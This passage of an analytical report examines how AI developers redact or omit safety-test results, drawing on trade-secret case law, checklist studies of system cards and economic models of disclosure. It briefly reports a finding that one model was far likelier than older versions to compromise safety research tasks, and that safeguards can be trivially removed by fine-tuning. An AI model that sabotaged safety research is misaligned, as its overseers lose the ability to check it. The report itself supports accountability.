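Developers may also rely on tests of one model to support claims about another. This can be reasonable if the new model is the old one with a little more training, but less so if the developer changed the data, the rewards or the architecture. The same problem can arise within a single release, as with OpenAI's tests of a near-final version of o1. Readers need to know what changed between the two versions to check that the results carry over, but competitors would also want that information.

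However, readers usually need less detail than competitors do. A developer could state that it never scored the model's written reasoning, or that two models share the same base and differ only in a final stage of training. Neither statement would let a competitor reproduce the method. Hattingh similarly points out that xAI could say that it filters its data without revealing a new filtering technique.

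A general statement may not be enough when the answer is complicated. If the developer scored the reasoning in some tasks but not others, readers need to know which tasks, how often and for what purpose. Those details may reveal much of the method, which gives the developer a real commercial reason to withhold them from the public. An external reviewer should still see the training records and report whether they support the safety claim.

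### How promises of secrecy can limit later laws

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984), the justices held that this protection extends to trade secrets. Monsanto had challenged a federal law that let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) disclose pesticide data and use one company's data to assess another company's product. The outcome depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted its data:

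- Before 22 October 1972, the pesticide law made no promise about safety data. Monsanto could not reasonably expect permanent secrecy in an industry under such close public scrutiny, so disclosure would not be a taking.
- From then until 30 September 1978, companies could mark data as trade secrets, and the law guaranteed confidentiality. Disclosing those data could be a taking.
- After that date, companies knew that the EPA could disclose most safety data. By submitting data anyway in return for permission to sell a pesticide, they accepted the condition.

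The Court found no constitutional defect in the provisions and lifted the trial court's ban on enforcing them, so Hattingh is wrong to write that it "struck down" part of the law. If disclosure of the 1972–78 data amounted to a taking, Monsanto could sue the government for compensation. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed about the earliest data. She argued that officials already faced criminal penalties for disclosing trade secrets without authority, which gave companies at least as strong a reason to expect secrecy as the 1972 law did.

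The First Circuit's *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002) concerned secrets that companies had not yet handed over. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to give the state a list of each brand's ingredients in order of quantity. The state could publish a list if there was a reasonable scientific basis for thinking that this "could reduce risks to public health" and if its attorney general advised that publication would not be an unconstitutional taking. The companies sued and won, but the two judges in the majority gave different reasons.

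Judge Juan Torruella weighed the companies' expectations, the economic damage and the character of the state's action. He found that the companies had some reasonable expectation of secrecy and might lose a great deal, but he rested his decision mainly on the word "could". He wrote that a state should have to show more than a possible benefit if it wanted to destroy valuable secrets, and that he might have reconsidered if the law had been better tailored to public health. Judge Bruce Selya thought the weighing unnecessary because he believed that once a company reasonably expects secrecy, the government must pay if it discloses the secret. The third judge dissented.

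The two cases show how an early promise can restrict a later legislature. Congress could change the rules for new pesticide data in 1978, but the government might have had to pay companies if it published data they had submitted under the earlier guarantee. The tobacco decision suggests that even a law covering future submissions can be vulnerable if companies developed their secrets under general legal protection. Hattingh fears that AI laws with unqualified exemptions for trade secrets will create this kind of expectation. That concern is reasonable, though permission to redact under today's law is a much weaker assurance than the guarantee Monsanto received.

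Including a public-interest exception early can weaken later claims that disclosure is a taking of property. In the Oregon drug case, the Ninth Circuit rejected the industry's claim that every use of the state's exception would be a taking. Judge Carlos Bea, who dissented on another issue, agreed on this one because Oregon's trade secret laws had long contained such an exception, so companies could not reasonably expect absolute protection. Companies can still challenge particular disclosures.

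The law remains unsettled. In June 2026 the Supreme Court asked the federal government whether to hear the Oregon case (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*). One question in the industry's petition is whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can ever reasonably expect their trade secrets to stay secret (SCOTUSblog, *PhRMA v. O'Day*). xAI's appeal reached the Ninth Circuit on 18 November, and the judges seemed sceptical of the company's case (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). The court had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

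These cases limit what a government can force a company to reveal without paying for it. They do not stop an AI developer from publishing its own secrets, so leaving them out of a voluntary report is a business decision.

### Rules that put health and safety first

Other industries offer several ways to limit commercial secrecy. The court opinions in the pesticide and tobacco cases describe these:

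| Rule | What the public can learn | What can stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Federal pesticide law since 1978 | Health, safety and environmental data, even if they are trade secrets | Manufacturing processes and some ingredient details, unless disclosure is necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk |
| Federal law on toxic chemicals | Confidential business information, if disclosure is necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk | Other confidential business information |
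| Minnesota tobacco law | Which products contain certain named substances, such as arsenic and lead | The rest of the recipe |
| Texas tobacco law | Ingredient information that is not a trade secret | Trade secrets, although the state receives the full list |

Hattingh adds that California exempts certain "health and safety data" from trade secrecy, and that Pennsylvania can require disclosure of some information about storage tanks for health or environmental reasons even if it is a trade secret.

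The pesticide law is probably the most useful model for AI because it separates evidence about a product's safety from instructions for making it. An AI developer following the same principle would publish its test methods and results, including bad results, but could usually keep its training method secret. Since a training method can itself be safety evidence, the exception for unreasonable risks would matter more for AI than for pesticides. Someone other than the developer would have to decide when to use the exception, as the EPA does.

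Minnesota's approach would also work for a few training facts. For example, a rule could require every developer to say whether it scored written reasoning during training, without having to disclose the full method. Torruella suggested that a short list of dangerous ingredients might even serve the public better than a complete recipe, where readers could overlook them. Readers can overlook important facts in a long system card in the same way.

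In the Monsanto case, the trial court thought the public needed little more than the EPA's approval and an accurate label. The Supreme Court left Congress to decide how much should be disclosed, but observed that published data let outsiders check the agency's decisions and judge the risks specific to their own use of a product. A developer's "very low" risk rating is a similar label, and customers and researchers need the evidence behind it for the same reasons.

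### Privacy, contracts and legal prohibitions

Developers have a strong reason to protect personal information, but that reason rarely justifies removing a whole finding. If an account of misuse contains a user's name, medical history or private conversation, the developer can usually remove the identifying details and still explain what the model did. It could also report how many contractors had used a platform without naming them or quoting their chats. A rare case may identify someone even without a name, so the developer may have to describe it more generally.

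Contracts can also restrict what a developer publishes, such as when it licenses data from another company or uses an outside firm's private test questions. In a commentary on California's 2025 AI safety law, Martinez explains that confidentiality agreements usually allow disclosures that the law requires but may not cover those it only permits. A developer could therefore breach its contract by redacting too little or face regulatory penalties by redacting too much. Martinez recommends writing specific exceptions for safety disclosures into new agreements. A developer that knows it will have to report on its models but signs a contract without such an exception has a weaker excuse for leaving out a material result.

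A legal prohibition leaves the developer less choice. For instance, a developer may be unable to publish classified information from a government tester, even if it thinks publication would serve the public interest. It can still ask the government to approve a less specific statement, and it can name the law it is relying on unless even that would reveal the secret.

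## How much do published reports leave out, and do they say so?

Since 2025, several groups of researchers have tried to measure how much AI developers publish about safety. One group compared the biology tests in three reports with a checklist, and another asked whether companies test their models both with and without safeguards. Two larger counts covered 13 companies and 857 model releases. All four found that developers leave out a great deal. They mostly recorded only whether a detail was there, so it is less clear whether developers had a reason for leaving details out.

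### Three reports against a checklist

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues had proposed earlier that year. All three researchers had helped write the standard. The reports are OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison covers only chemistry and biology benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that produce a score.

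STREAM has 28 criteria, but at most 23 apply to any one test because some are alternatives. For example, different criteria apply depending on whether people or a model graded the answers. For most tests, two of the three researchers separately judged whether the developer had satisfied each criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three then met to settle disagreements, and they sent their judgements to the companies for comment.

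OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best result on any test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. Across all their tests, the three companies between them at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria and fully met eight, so each could improve a good deal by copying the other two. None of the three reports even partly met the other seven criteria.

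The main findings in each of STREAM's six groups of criteria were:

| Group of criteria | What the developers reported |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | None gave an example question |
| Test design and scoring | OpenAI explained how it had changed ProtocolQA, but not how its choice of an easier format might affect a virology test |
| Drawing out the model's ability | None fully described the prompts, tools and number of attempts |
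| The model's performance | Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for the virology test; OpenAI and Anthropic did not |
| Comparison with people | OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores for the virology test; Google DeepMind did not |
| Interpretation | None specified what results would have changed its conclusion |

Some of these gaps could change a reader's view of the model. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether its abilities were a concern. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the others. The comparison isn't exact for the virology test, because the experts had taken a harder version.

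OpenAI's choice of format had a similar effect. It used a version of the virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. A reader could reasonably have concluded that o3 was no better at virology. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models on a version that requires every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. OpenAI wasn't ignoring advice, because SecureBio only recommended the harder version after OpenAI published its report, but it could have warned readers that the easier format might hide a difference.

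Anthropic's report covered a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons but gave no example, so readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a course of action. Reed and colleagues suggested publishing one question with its most sensitive parts removed, such as the name of a pathogen, and noted that OpenAI had done this in 2024. Publishing one question would also do little to contaminate the rest of the test.

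The study is careful but small, covering one risk and one kind of test. The researchers deliberately picked some of the most detailed reports available, so reports across the industry were probably less detailed. The developers had written their reports before STREAM came out, and Reed and colleagues have the impression that reports have become more detailed over time. The counts also give every criterion the same weight, although a missing human baseline can matter much more to a reader than a missing description of the graders.

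### Tests with and without safeguards

A model may score badly on questions about weapons because it can't answer them or because it refuses to. A developer can find out which by testing both a version that does not refuse and the version customers will use. The first score matters most to anyone worried that a user will get past the safeguards or that a thief will steal the weights. The second helps readers judge whether the safeguards work.

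Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argued that companies should publish evaluation results for their models from before and after adding safety mitigations. The researchers, from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, reviewed documents from six developers but did not score them against a checklist. They credited only OpenAI's system card for o1 with a detailed comparison of the two versions.

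Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models for weapons risks. It did not say how often that version refused, and it gave no results for the version with safeguards. Google reported dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards in place. It said the model refused more often than its predecessors but gave no rate. Google also let customers train Gemini 1.5 further on data of their choice, which Bowen and colleagues say made the safeguards trivial to remove, so results without safeguards would have been more relevant to those customers.

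Meta disclosed less than the other American companies. Its public account of weapons testing for Llama 3.1 was a single sentence reporting no "meaningful uplift", and readers could not tell whether Meta had tested the model with or without safeguards. Alibaba published a brief check of how its Qwen-2 model handled requests about subjects such as crime and fraud. DeepSeek published no safety evaluation in its model card for V3.

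These were mostly models from 2024, and practice has since improved in at least some cases. Meta's report on its newer Muse Spark model covers both stages, according to Samadi. Meta said the model's chemistry and biology abilities had probably reached its high-risk category before safeguards, and explained why it considered the remaining risk acceptable.

Some outside testers now get more access too. Bowen and colleagues found that METR and the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) had tested only models with safeguards. For the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI gave SecureBio one version of the model with full safeguards, one with the biological classifiers switched off, and one with no biological safeguards. An early version without the classifiers rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which provided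 an update that refused every request. SecureBio would have missed the weakness if it had tested only versions with full safeguards, because those had refused throughout.

### A hundred facts about each company

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is much broader. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each fact the company adequately disclosed about its main model. The indicators include the sources of training data, the energy used in training, safety tests and the model's effects on the economy. The average score was just under 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 in the first index in 2023.

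IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta had scores in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

The researchers found a pattern in safety testing similar to the one Reed and colleagues had found in biology. Companies published many results but often too little about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, so outsiders can't rule out contamination.

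The fall from 58 to 41 is harder to interpret, because the researchers changed the indicators significantly and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. They also changed how they collected information. In 2024 they scored only companies that submitted a report about themselves, and these reports contained much new information. In 2025 they gathered the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and xAI. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so a low score may partly reflect unwillingness to take part.

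Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Most companies that were scored in both years also lost points, with Anthropic down 5, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29. But the index is a poor guide to how much safety evidence a company withholds, because a company can gain many points for disclosing facts about data and energy that have little to do with catastrophic risk.

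### 857 releases from nine Chinese companies

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, applied a less demanding test in 2026, checking only whether a developer had published any safety result for a particular model. The firm reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, The Indian Express reported. It found results for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Only nine of the models had results available by the day of launch.

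To count, a result had to be specific to a named model and concern something like harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks, privacy or dangerous capabilities. General claims that a company had trained or tested a model for safety did not count. The firm's researchers searched model cards, release notes and technical reports, and found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 releases. The remaining 13 presumably included a safety statement too vague to count.

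The percentage depends heavily on what counts as a release. According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), the total includes 116 research models, and SemiAnalysis did not count a main model's test results for its other sizes and versions. A company that released six sizes of one model and published tests of only the largest would therefore score one in six. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the companies by their percentages because they name and divide their versions differently.

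SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, so we can't use the count to judge how far behind the Chinese companies are. American companies would probably also score well below 100% if someone counted every small or experimental model since 2021. SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. That finding is more informative because it doesn't depend on the number of releases.

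Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) judged Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers.

### Biology in the latest reports

Recent system cards contain more about biology than most of the reports in these studies. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models in November 2026, which makes them easy to compare. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's account of its biology exercise. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the company's tests, and Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes several of them. The table takes OpenAI's conclusion and the direction of its scores from thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

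| | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion on biology | Has not crossed the higher of two thresholds | Meets the High threshold |
| Tests | An exercise for expert teams, with one scenario on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths | Separate sets for the High and Critical thresholds, plus exploratory tests such as Bio-Probe and EUREKA-Bench |
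| Scores | No team's plan has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | Slightly down on the High tests, slightly up overall on the Critical ones |
| Point of comparison | Graders' estimate of the time needed to match the teams' work without the model: 15 working days, against 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 | Earlier OpenAI models |
| Withheld detail and stated reason | Marks redactions in its risk reports, with brief reasons such as "public safety considerations" | Describes the data behind Bio-Probe as private results that academics have not yet shared publicly |

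Anthropic's figures are detailed, but they support different conclusions. The estimated time saved nearly doubled, and 13 of the 16 people in the bacteriophage scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But feasibility stayed low, and Anthropic reported that the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. Readers need to know how the company weighed these results. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with its decision but wanted to know what higher number would have met the threshold. Reed and colleagues had found the same gap in all three reports from spring 2025.

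Anthropic's automated tests have also aged. MCNAIR's outside review of the biology judgement for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported that, as far as the reviewers knew, the newest automated test for the higher threshold dated from the May card for Claude Opus 4.8. As models improve, an old test may no longer distinguish well between them.

OpenAI generally makes it easy to see which tests it ran. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026) gives each of eight biology tests its own section. The name of one, "Multi-select Virology Troubleshooting", suggests that the company has moved to a harder format like the one SecureBio recommended after o3.

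Bio-Probe is a better test because its data is withheld. OpenAI collected 21 experimental results from seven academics and had the model estimate how likely each experiment was to support a hypothesis. The academics had not published the results, so they were unlikely to be in the model's training data. Outsiders can't repeat the test for now, but they can understand why, and they know how small the sample is.

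Samadi says Meta's Muse Spark report is also detailed, with scorecards, confidence intervals and a record of changes. But when Meta relies on safeguards to reduce a high risk to an acceptable level, readers need strong evidence about those safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers credited Meta with giving more detail on how it identifies risks, but asked it to make its thresholds measurable.

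Google DeepMind's three documents for Gemini 3 Pro date from late 2025. In the model card, the company reported that Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of the company's Critical Capability Levels, its thresholds for severe risks. According to Samadi, another of the documents explains where the scores came from, including some for competitors' models that Google took from the competitors without running tests to check them.

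### Details withheld and details that are just absent

The headline figures in all these studies mostly don't separate the details a developer said it was withholding from those it never mentioned. Reed and colleagues did the most to separate them. They counted a criterion as met if the developer said it had left something out because it was sensitive and a third party had vouched for the missing material. They gave no credit for a stated reason alone, however good.

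Developers may have had good reasons for some of the gaps. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may leave out example questions for security, and prompting details for security or commercial advantage. These are outside researchers' guesses, however, and they can't replace an explanation from the developers themselves.

It is hard to see a reason for other gaps. Google DeepMind could have copied the human scores for its biology tests from already public papers. Anthropic could have defined "low-refusal" without helping anyone make a weapon, and Meta could have said which version of Llama 3.1 it had tested. These omissions look more like carelessness or a lack of interest in outside readers than secrecy.

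Marking redactions at least lets readers dispute them, which they can't do if they don't know that something was left out. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes a section on the scope of its redactions, so readers can argue that the scope is too wide.

Researchers can count marked redactions by reading the document. To count unmarked omissions, they need a list of what the developer should have included, and they will miss anything that isn't on the list. STREAM is a standard for how developers report their tests, so it would not have exposed the unfiltered contractor traffic that Anthropic left out of its February risk report. A high score on a checklist is therefore good evidence that a developer reports its tests well, but weak evidence that it has reported everything material.

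Comparing one report with the next can reveal some other omissions. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared Anthropic's June 2026 system card with four of its earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data, but still disclosed more about contamination than the other two companies. Someone who read only the June card would not notice that Anthropic had dropped those details.

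### Why page counts mislead

The number of pages a company devotes to safety is easy to check. A count of zero is informative, but any higher count is a poor guide to whether a reader can check the conclusion. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records these page counts, among other things. Its entries include a 29-page alignment assessment from Anthropic and another company's 22-page technical report, which contains nothing on safety evaluations.

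Anthropic's 124-page card for Claude 4 does not include the example question that Reed and colleagues looked for, which would have taken half a page. Total length also depends on which documents someone counts. One entry in the 2025 index lists a 17-page model card and a linked 45-page technical paper, so the developer could appear to have published 17 pages or 62.

Long reports can make important findings harder to notice. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 runs to 319 pages, according to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The card includes the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula's researchers complained that Anthropic had quietly placed this and other setbacks beneath a reassuring headline. Anthropic omitted nothing in this case, but a busy official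 or journalist could easily have missed the finding.

### Missing results and missing tests

We can't tell from these counts how many tests the companies ran. SemiAnalysis said that it was measuring disclosure and that the companies might have tested their models privately. Arab 48 noted, for instance, that DeepSeek says in a general document that it carries out safety evaluations and simulated attacks. That statement doesn't count as a result, because it isn't tied to any model and gives no finding, but it is some evidence that the company does test.

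Outside bodies have also tested Chinese models without disclosing which model each result belongs to. CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, released safety evaluations of 15 models from three companies in July 2025. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that the tests found serious risks, but most of the results are anonymous. Under SemiAnalysis's definition, an anonymous result doesn't count toward a company's total, even if the test was thorough and the company knows how its model did.

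The same is true of American companies. Meta said that it had tested Llama 3.1 for weapons risks, but it published only a single sentence, from which we can learn how much it reported but very little about how well it tested. The tests may have been excellent, but a business deciding whether to build on Llama 3.1 could not see the results or tell whether the tests were thorough.

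## What can a reader infer from missing detail?

A checklist can show that a detail is missing but not why. Economists have studied a similar problem since the early 1980s, asking what a buyer should infer when a seller who knows about a product keeps quiet. Their basic result is that the buyer should treat silence as bad news, but this result depends on conditions that AI safety reports often don't meet.

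### Why silence should give bad news away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller with closed boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. Customers know that the seller has counted the apples. The seller can say nothing, or something vague, but can't lie. A customer can conclude that an unlabelled box is empty, because if it held three apples, the seller could have written "at least three" on it and charged more. By the same reasoning, "at least six" means exactly six. The seller gains nothing by being vague and might as well state the true number. Economists call this unravelling. Grossman assumed a monopolist who would never meet the customer again, because such a seller has the most to gain from misleading people, and the result still held.

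In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and can hide any of them but can't misreport them. The salesman can always get a fair price by showing everything, so he will never choose a report that makes the product look worse than it is. Since no product is undervalued and a rational buyer's estimates must be right on average, no product can be overvalued either, and the salesman gains nothing by hiding data. Milgrom describes the buyer's attitude as "extreme skepticism".

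This inference works only if the buyer knows that something is missing. Milgrom points out that his buyer can, in effect, verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", but readers of a safety report can't. Nobody reading Anthropic's February 2026 report had a reason to wonder about the contractor platforms it left out, so readers could not have inferred anything from the omission.

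### How an innocent silence gives cover

Unravelling also fails if sellers sometimes have an innocent reason to say nothing. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), the accounting researcher Ronald Dye tried to explain why managers hold back news that would move the share price without affecting future earnings. The explanation now associated with the paper is that investors aren't sure the managers have any news. According to Jung and Kwon's *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988), investors can't tell whether a silent manager is uninformed or hiding something bad, so disclosure is only partial. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose quality test is occasionally inconclusive.

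Grossman's apple example can show how much sellers who never counted their apples help others hide a low count. Suppose a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from 0 to 100, and a quarter of sellers never counted. A seller who did count will leave the label off if the box holds fewer apples than customers expect in an unlabelled one. The cut-off is about 33. Uncounted boxes hold 50 apples on average, and deliberately unlabelled ones hold about 17. The two groups are equally common, so customers expect about 33 apples in an unlabelled box.

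In general, if a share *p* of sellers never counted, the cut-off is 100 × √*p* / (1 + √*p*). Even if only one seller in a hundred never counted, the others would leave the label off any box with fewer than about nine apples, and about nine in ten unlabelled boxes would have been left unlabelled on purpose.

### Security as the innocent cause

An AI developer that withholds a test result for security reasons usually knows the result, unlike the seller who never counted. But the effect on the reader is much the same, because the gap may have nothing to do with whether the result was good or bad. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) comes closer to this situation. It describes a theory of managers who hold some information that would be harmful to disclose and some that would not.

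A hypothetical developer has 100 test results, 80 good and 20 bad. It must withhold 30 of them for security reasons, chosen without regard to the result, so 24 of the 30 are good and 6 are bad. The developer could withhold only those 30, or it could also withhold the other 14 bad results and cite security for those too.

| | Security redactions only | Other bad results withheld too |
|---|---|---|
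| Good results published | 56 | 56 |
| Bad results published | 14 | 0 |
| Good results withheld | 24 | 24 |
| Bad results withheld | 6 | 20 |
| Bad share of withheld results | 20% | About 45% |

In the second case, a trusting reader sees 56 good results and no bad ones, and concludes that the model also passed the missing 44. A reader who assumes the worst, like Milgrom's buyer, counts all 44 as bad, more than twice the true number. Readers rarely know how many bad results to expect, but one who knew that 20 of the 100 were bad would realize the label was misleading, because the chance of 44 random redactions covering every bad result is less than one in a hundred million.

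Now suppose a trusted reviewer reads everything and confirms that the developer withheld only the 30. The share of missing results that are bad returns to 20%, the same as among the 70 published ones, so readers can no longer infer anything about a result from its absence. They can also treat the published results as a sample and estimate that about six of the missing ones are bad, without seeing any of the dangerous text. The reviewer has checked that the developer reported everything except what security forbids, which is close to the statement that Milgrom's buyer could verify.

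An honest developer has reason to want this check, because without it suspicious readers will count some of its 24 good withheld results against it. Grossman found something similar for products whose quality buyers can't verify. The seller of a good product can offer a full warranty against breakdown, so buyers can take a partial warranty as a sign of poor quality. If outside review were cheap and routine, readers could treat a refusal to allow it the same way. At present, a developer may have other reasons to go without a review, such as too little time before a release or too few reviewers it trusts with dangerous material.

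Security redactions can remove bad results more often than good ones, although the example assumes they fall evenly on both. When a model gives an expert-level answer to a question about weapons, the answer is both a bad result and dangerous to publish. Suppose that 12 of the 30 forbidden results were bad instead of 6. The developer would publish 62 good results and 8 bad ones, and a reader who used those as a sample would expect three or four bad results among the missing 30. The reviewer could truthfully confirm that every redaction was for security, and the reader's estimate would still be far too low. To prevent this, the reviewer would also have to say roughly how many of the withheld results were bad, or whether they changed the conclusion.

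### Are people suspicious enough?

These models assume that readers reason carefully about silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this assumption in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. In their game, a sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to a receiver, who then guessed the number. The receiver earned more for a more accurate guess, while the sender earned more for a higher one. A sender with a 5 should therefore show it. Silence could then mean 4 at most, so a sender with a 4 should show it too. The same reasoning applies to 3 and 2, so in theory the receiver should conclude that a silent sender has a 1.

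In practice, senders showed good numbers and hid bad ones. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, at least when they got no repeated feedback. The senders' beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average, so they were exploiting a real weakness. The lack of feedback makes the result more relevant to safety reports, because readers rarely see redacted text later and so seldom learn whether they guessed right.

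A sender can also disclose only part of what it knows, and the receiver then has to ask why the sender chose that part. Farina and Leccese's *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* points out that receivers who don't ask this can be naive about what is missing, which lets the sender benefit from withholding information.

Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, separated hiding evidence from picking the best of it. A sender saw signals about an unknown state and could show a receiver at most one or at most three of them, depending on the version of the game. In some versions the sender saw only as many signals as they could show, so they could hide a bad signal but not replace it with a better one. In others they saw 10 or 50. The researchers ran all six combinations and told everyone how many signals the sender saw and could show.

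When senders had no more signals than they could send, they often hid the bad ones. When they had plenty to choose from, they nearly always sent as many as they could and picked flattering ones. Receivers became more sceptical as the sender's choice widened, but their guesses were still too high in every version. Hidden and selected evidence led to mistakes of about the same size, but selection did more damage overall because it was much more common.

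This matters for system cards because a developer may run far more tests than it reports. Milgrom had already considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts, and found that the salesman would show the most favourable ones. The buyer should then assume that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. If the salesman has enough facts to choose from, the few he shows will look excellent for almost any product, so the buyer will learn almost nothing from them. Farina and colleagues conclude that forcing senders to fill their quota does little in such cases, since they fill it anyway. A rule that required a developer to publish ten test results would have the same weakness if the developer could pick the ten. Readers of a system card are also worse off than the people in the experiment, who knew how many signals the sender had seen.

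Some readers of safety reports look for gaps professionally, and they are probably more suspicious than people playing a number game for small sums. But professional investors read company filings too, and they still seem to miss bad news.

### Bad news in redacted contracts

US securities rules let companies redact parts of important contracts from public filings if the information is proprietary and doesn't matter to investors. In *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022), Dichu Bao, Yongtae Kim and Lixin Su tested whether companies also redact to hide bad news. They couldn't directly observe what managers knew, so as a proxy they used investors' bets that a company's shares would fall, excluding the portion that other factors explained. When these bets were unusually high, companies asked to redact more often in the following quarter.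 The link was stronger at companies with a lower risk of lawsuits, weaker monitoring by large investors, and chief executives with more to gain from the share price.

Redaction requests that companies made when these bets were high tended to precede poor results and poor share performance, while requests made when the bets were low tended to precede good performance, which suggests that the second group was protecting real secrets. As in the invented example, one permitted reason covered both honest and self-serving redactions. Evidence from a proxy is indirect, but it is more convincing than an anecdote like Tesla's almost 3,000 redactions from two quarters of 2017 in which it lost $955 million. A company can lose money and still have trade secrets.

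Since April 2019 companies have been able to make these redactions without approval in advance. *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?* (Thompson, Urcan and Yoon, 2022) found that companies redacted more often after the change. The increase alone is weak evidence that they were hiding material information, because honest redactions also became easier. But insider trading around redacted contracts also became more pronounced, and insiders would gain little from trading on immaterial information. Bao, Gong and Su found that insiders who sold shares after redacted filings made larger profits, particularly when the company had private bad news or trade secrets, or when the contract concerned research or licensing.

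### How AI developers differ from the sellers

Some assumptions in these disclosure models fit AI developers badly. Grossman's seller knows exactly how many apples are in the box, but a developer may not know which of its results are bad, because someone has to decide what a score means. Anthropic, for example, set 85% as the mark for a model that could replace its research staff. A developer that can't tell good results from bad ones can't choose to hide the bad ones. This should make readers slower to suspect a cover-up, but it gives them little reassurance that the AI model is safe.

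A developer can also be uninformed by choice, whereas the managers in Dye's explanation are uninformed by chance. The developer decides which tests to run, so it can avoid one that it expects to go badly and then truthfully say that it has no results to report. A reviewer who only compares the full report with the public version would miss this, because the result is missing from both.

Selective withholding can also be unintentional. Whether a passage would help an attacker is often a close call, and staff who expect an embarrassing result to draw criticism may find it easier to believe that the details are dangerous. Fourteen such decisions, each made in good faith, would produce the same 45% as a deliberate cover-up. An outsider deciding how far to trust a report therefore needs to know how the redactions relate to the results, not only whether the people who made them were honest.

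Disclosure also costs nothing in Grossman's model, so suspicious customers do no harm by forcing the seller to reveal everything. But if readers of safety reports assumed the worst about every gap, a developer with a good record would be under pressure to clear its name by publishing laboratory methods or working exploits, which could do a good deal of harm. Readers who want developers to keep withholding such things have to accept some gaps without assuming the worst, which is safer if someone they trust has seen the withheld text.

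Several things limit how much a developer is likely to hide. One is that some people dislike misleading others even when they would benefit from it. Farina and colleagues found a minority of senders who showed their best signals when the true state was good but withheld them when it was bad, apparently because they did not want to deceive the receiver. A large developer employs many people who might feel the same way, and Anthropic said that its technical staff could see the cuts in its April 2026 report. An employee who noticed that an embarrassing result had been cut and the cut attributed to security could object internally or tell someone outside. This check is weaker where few employees can see the full text, where confidentiality agreements discourage them from speaking, or where they share the company's view of what is dangerous.

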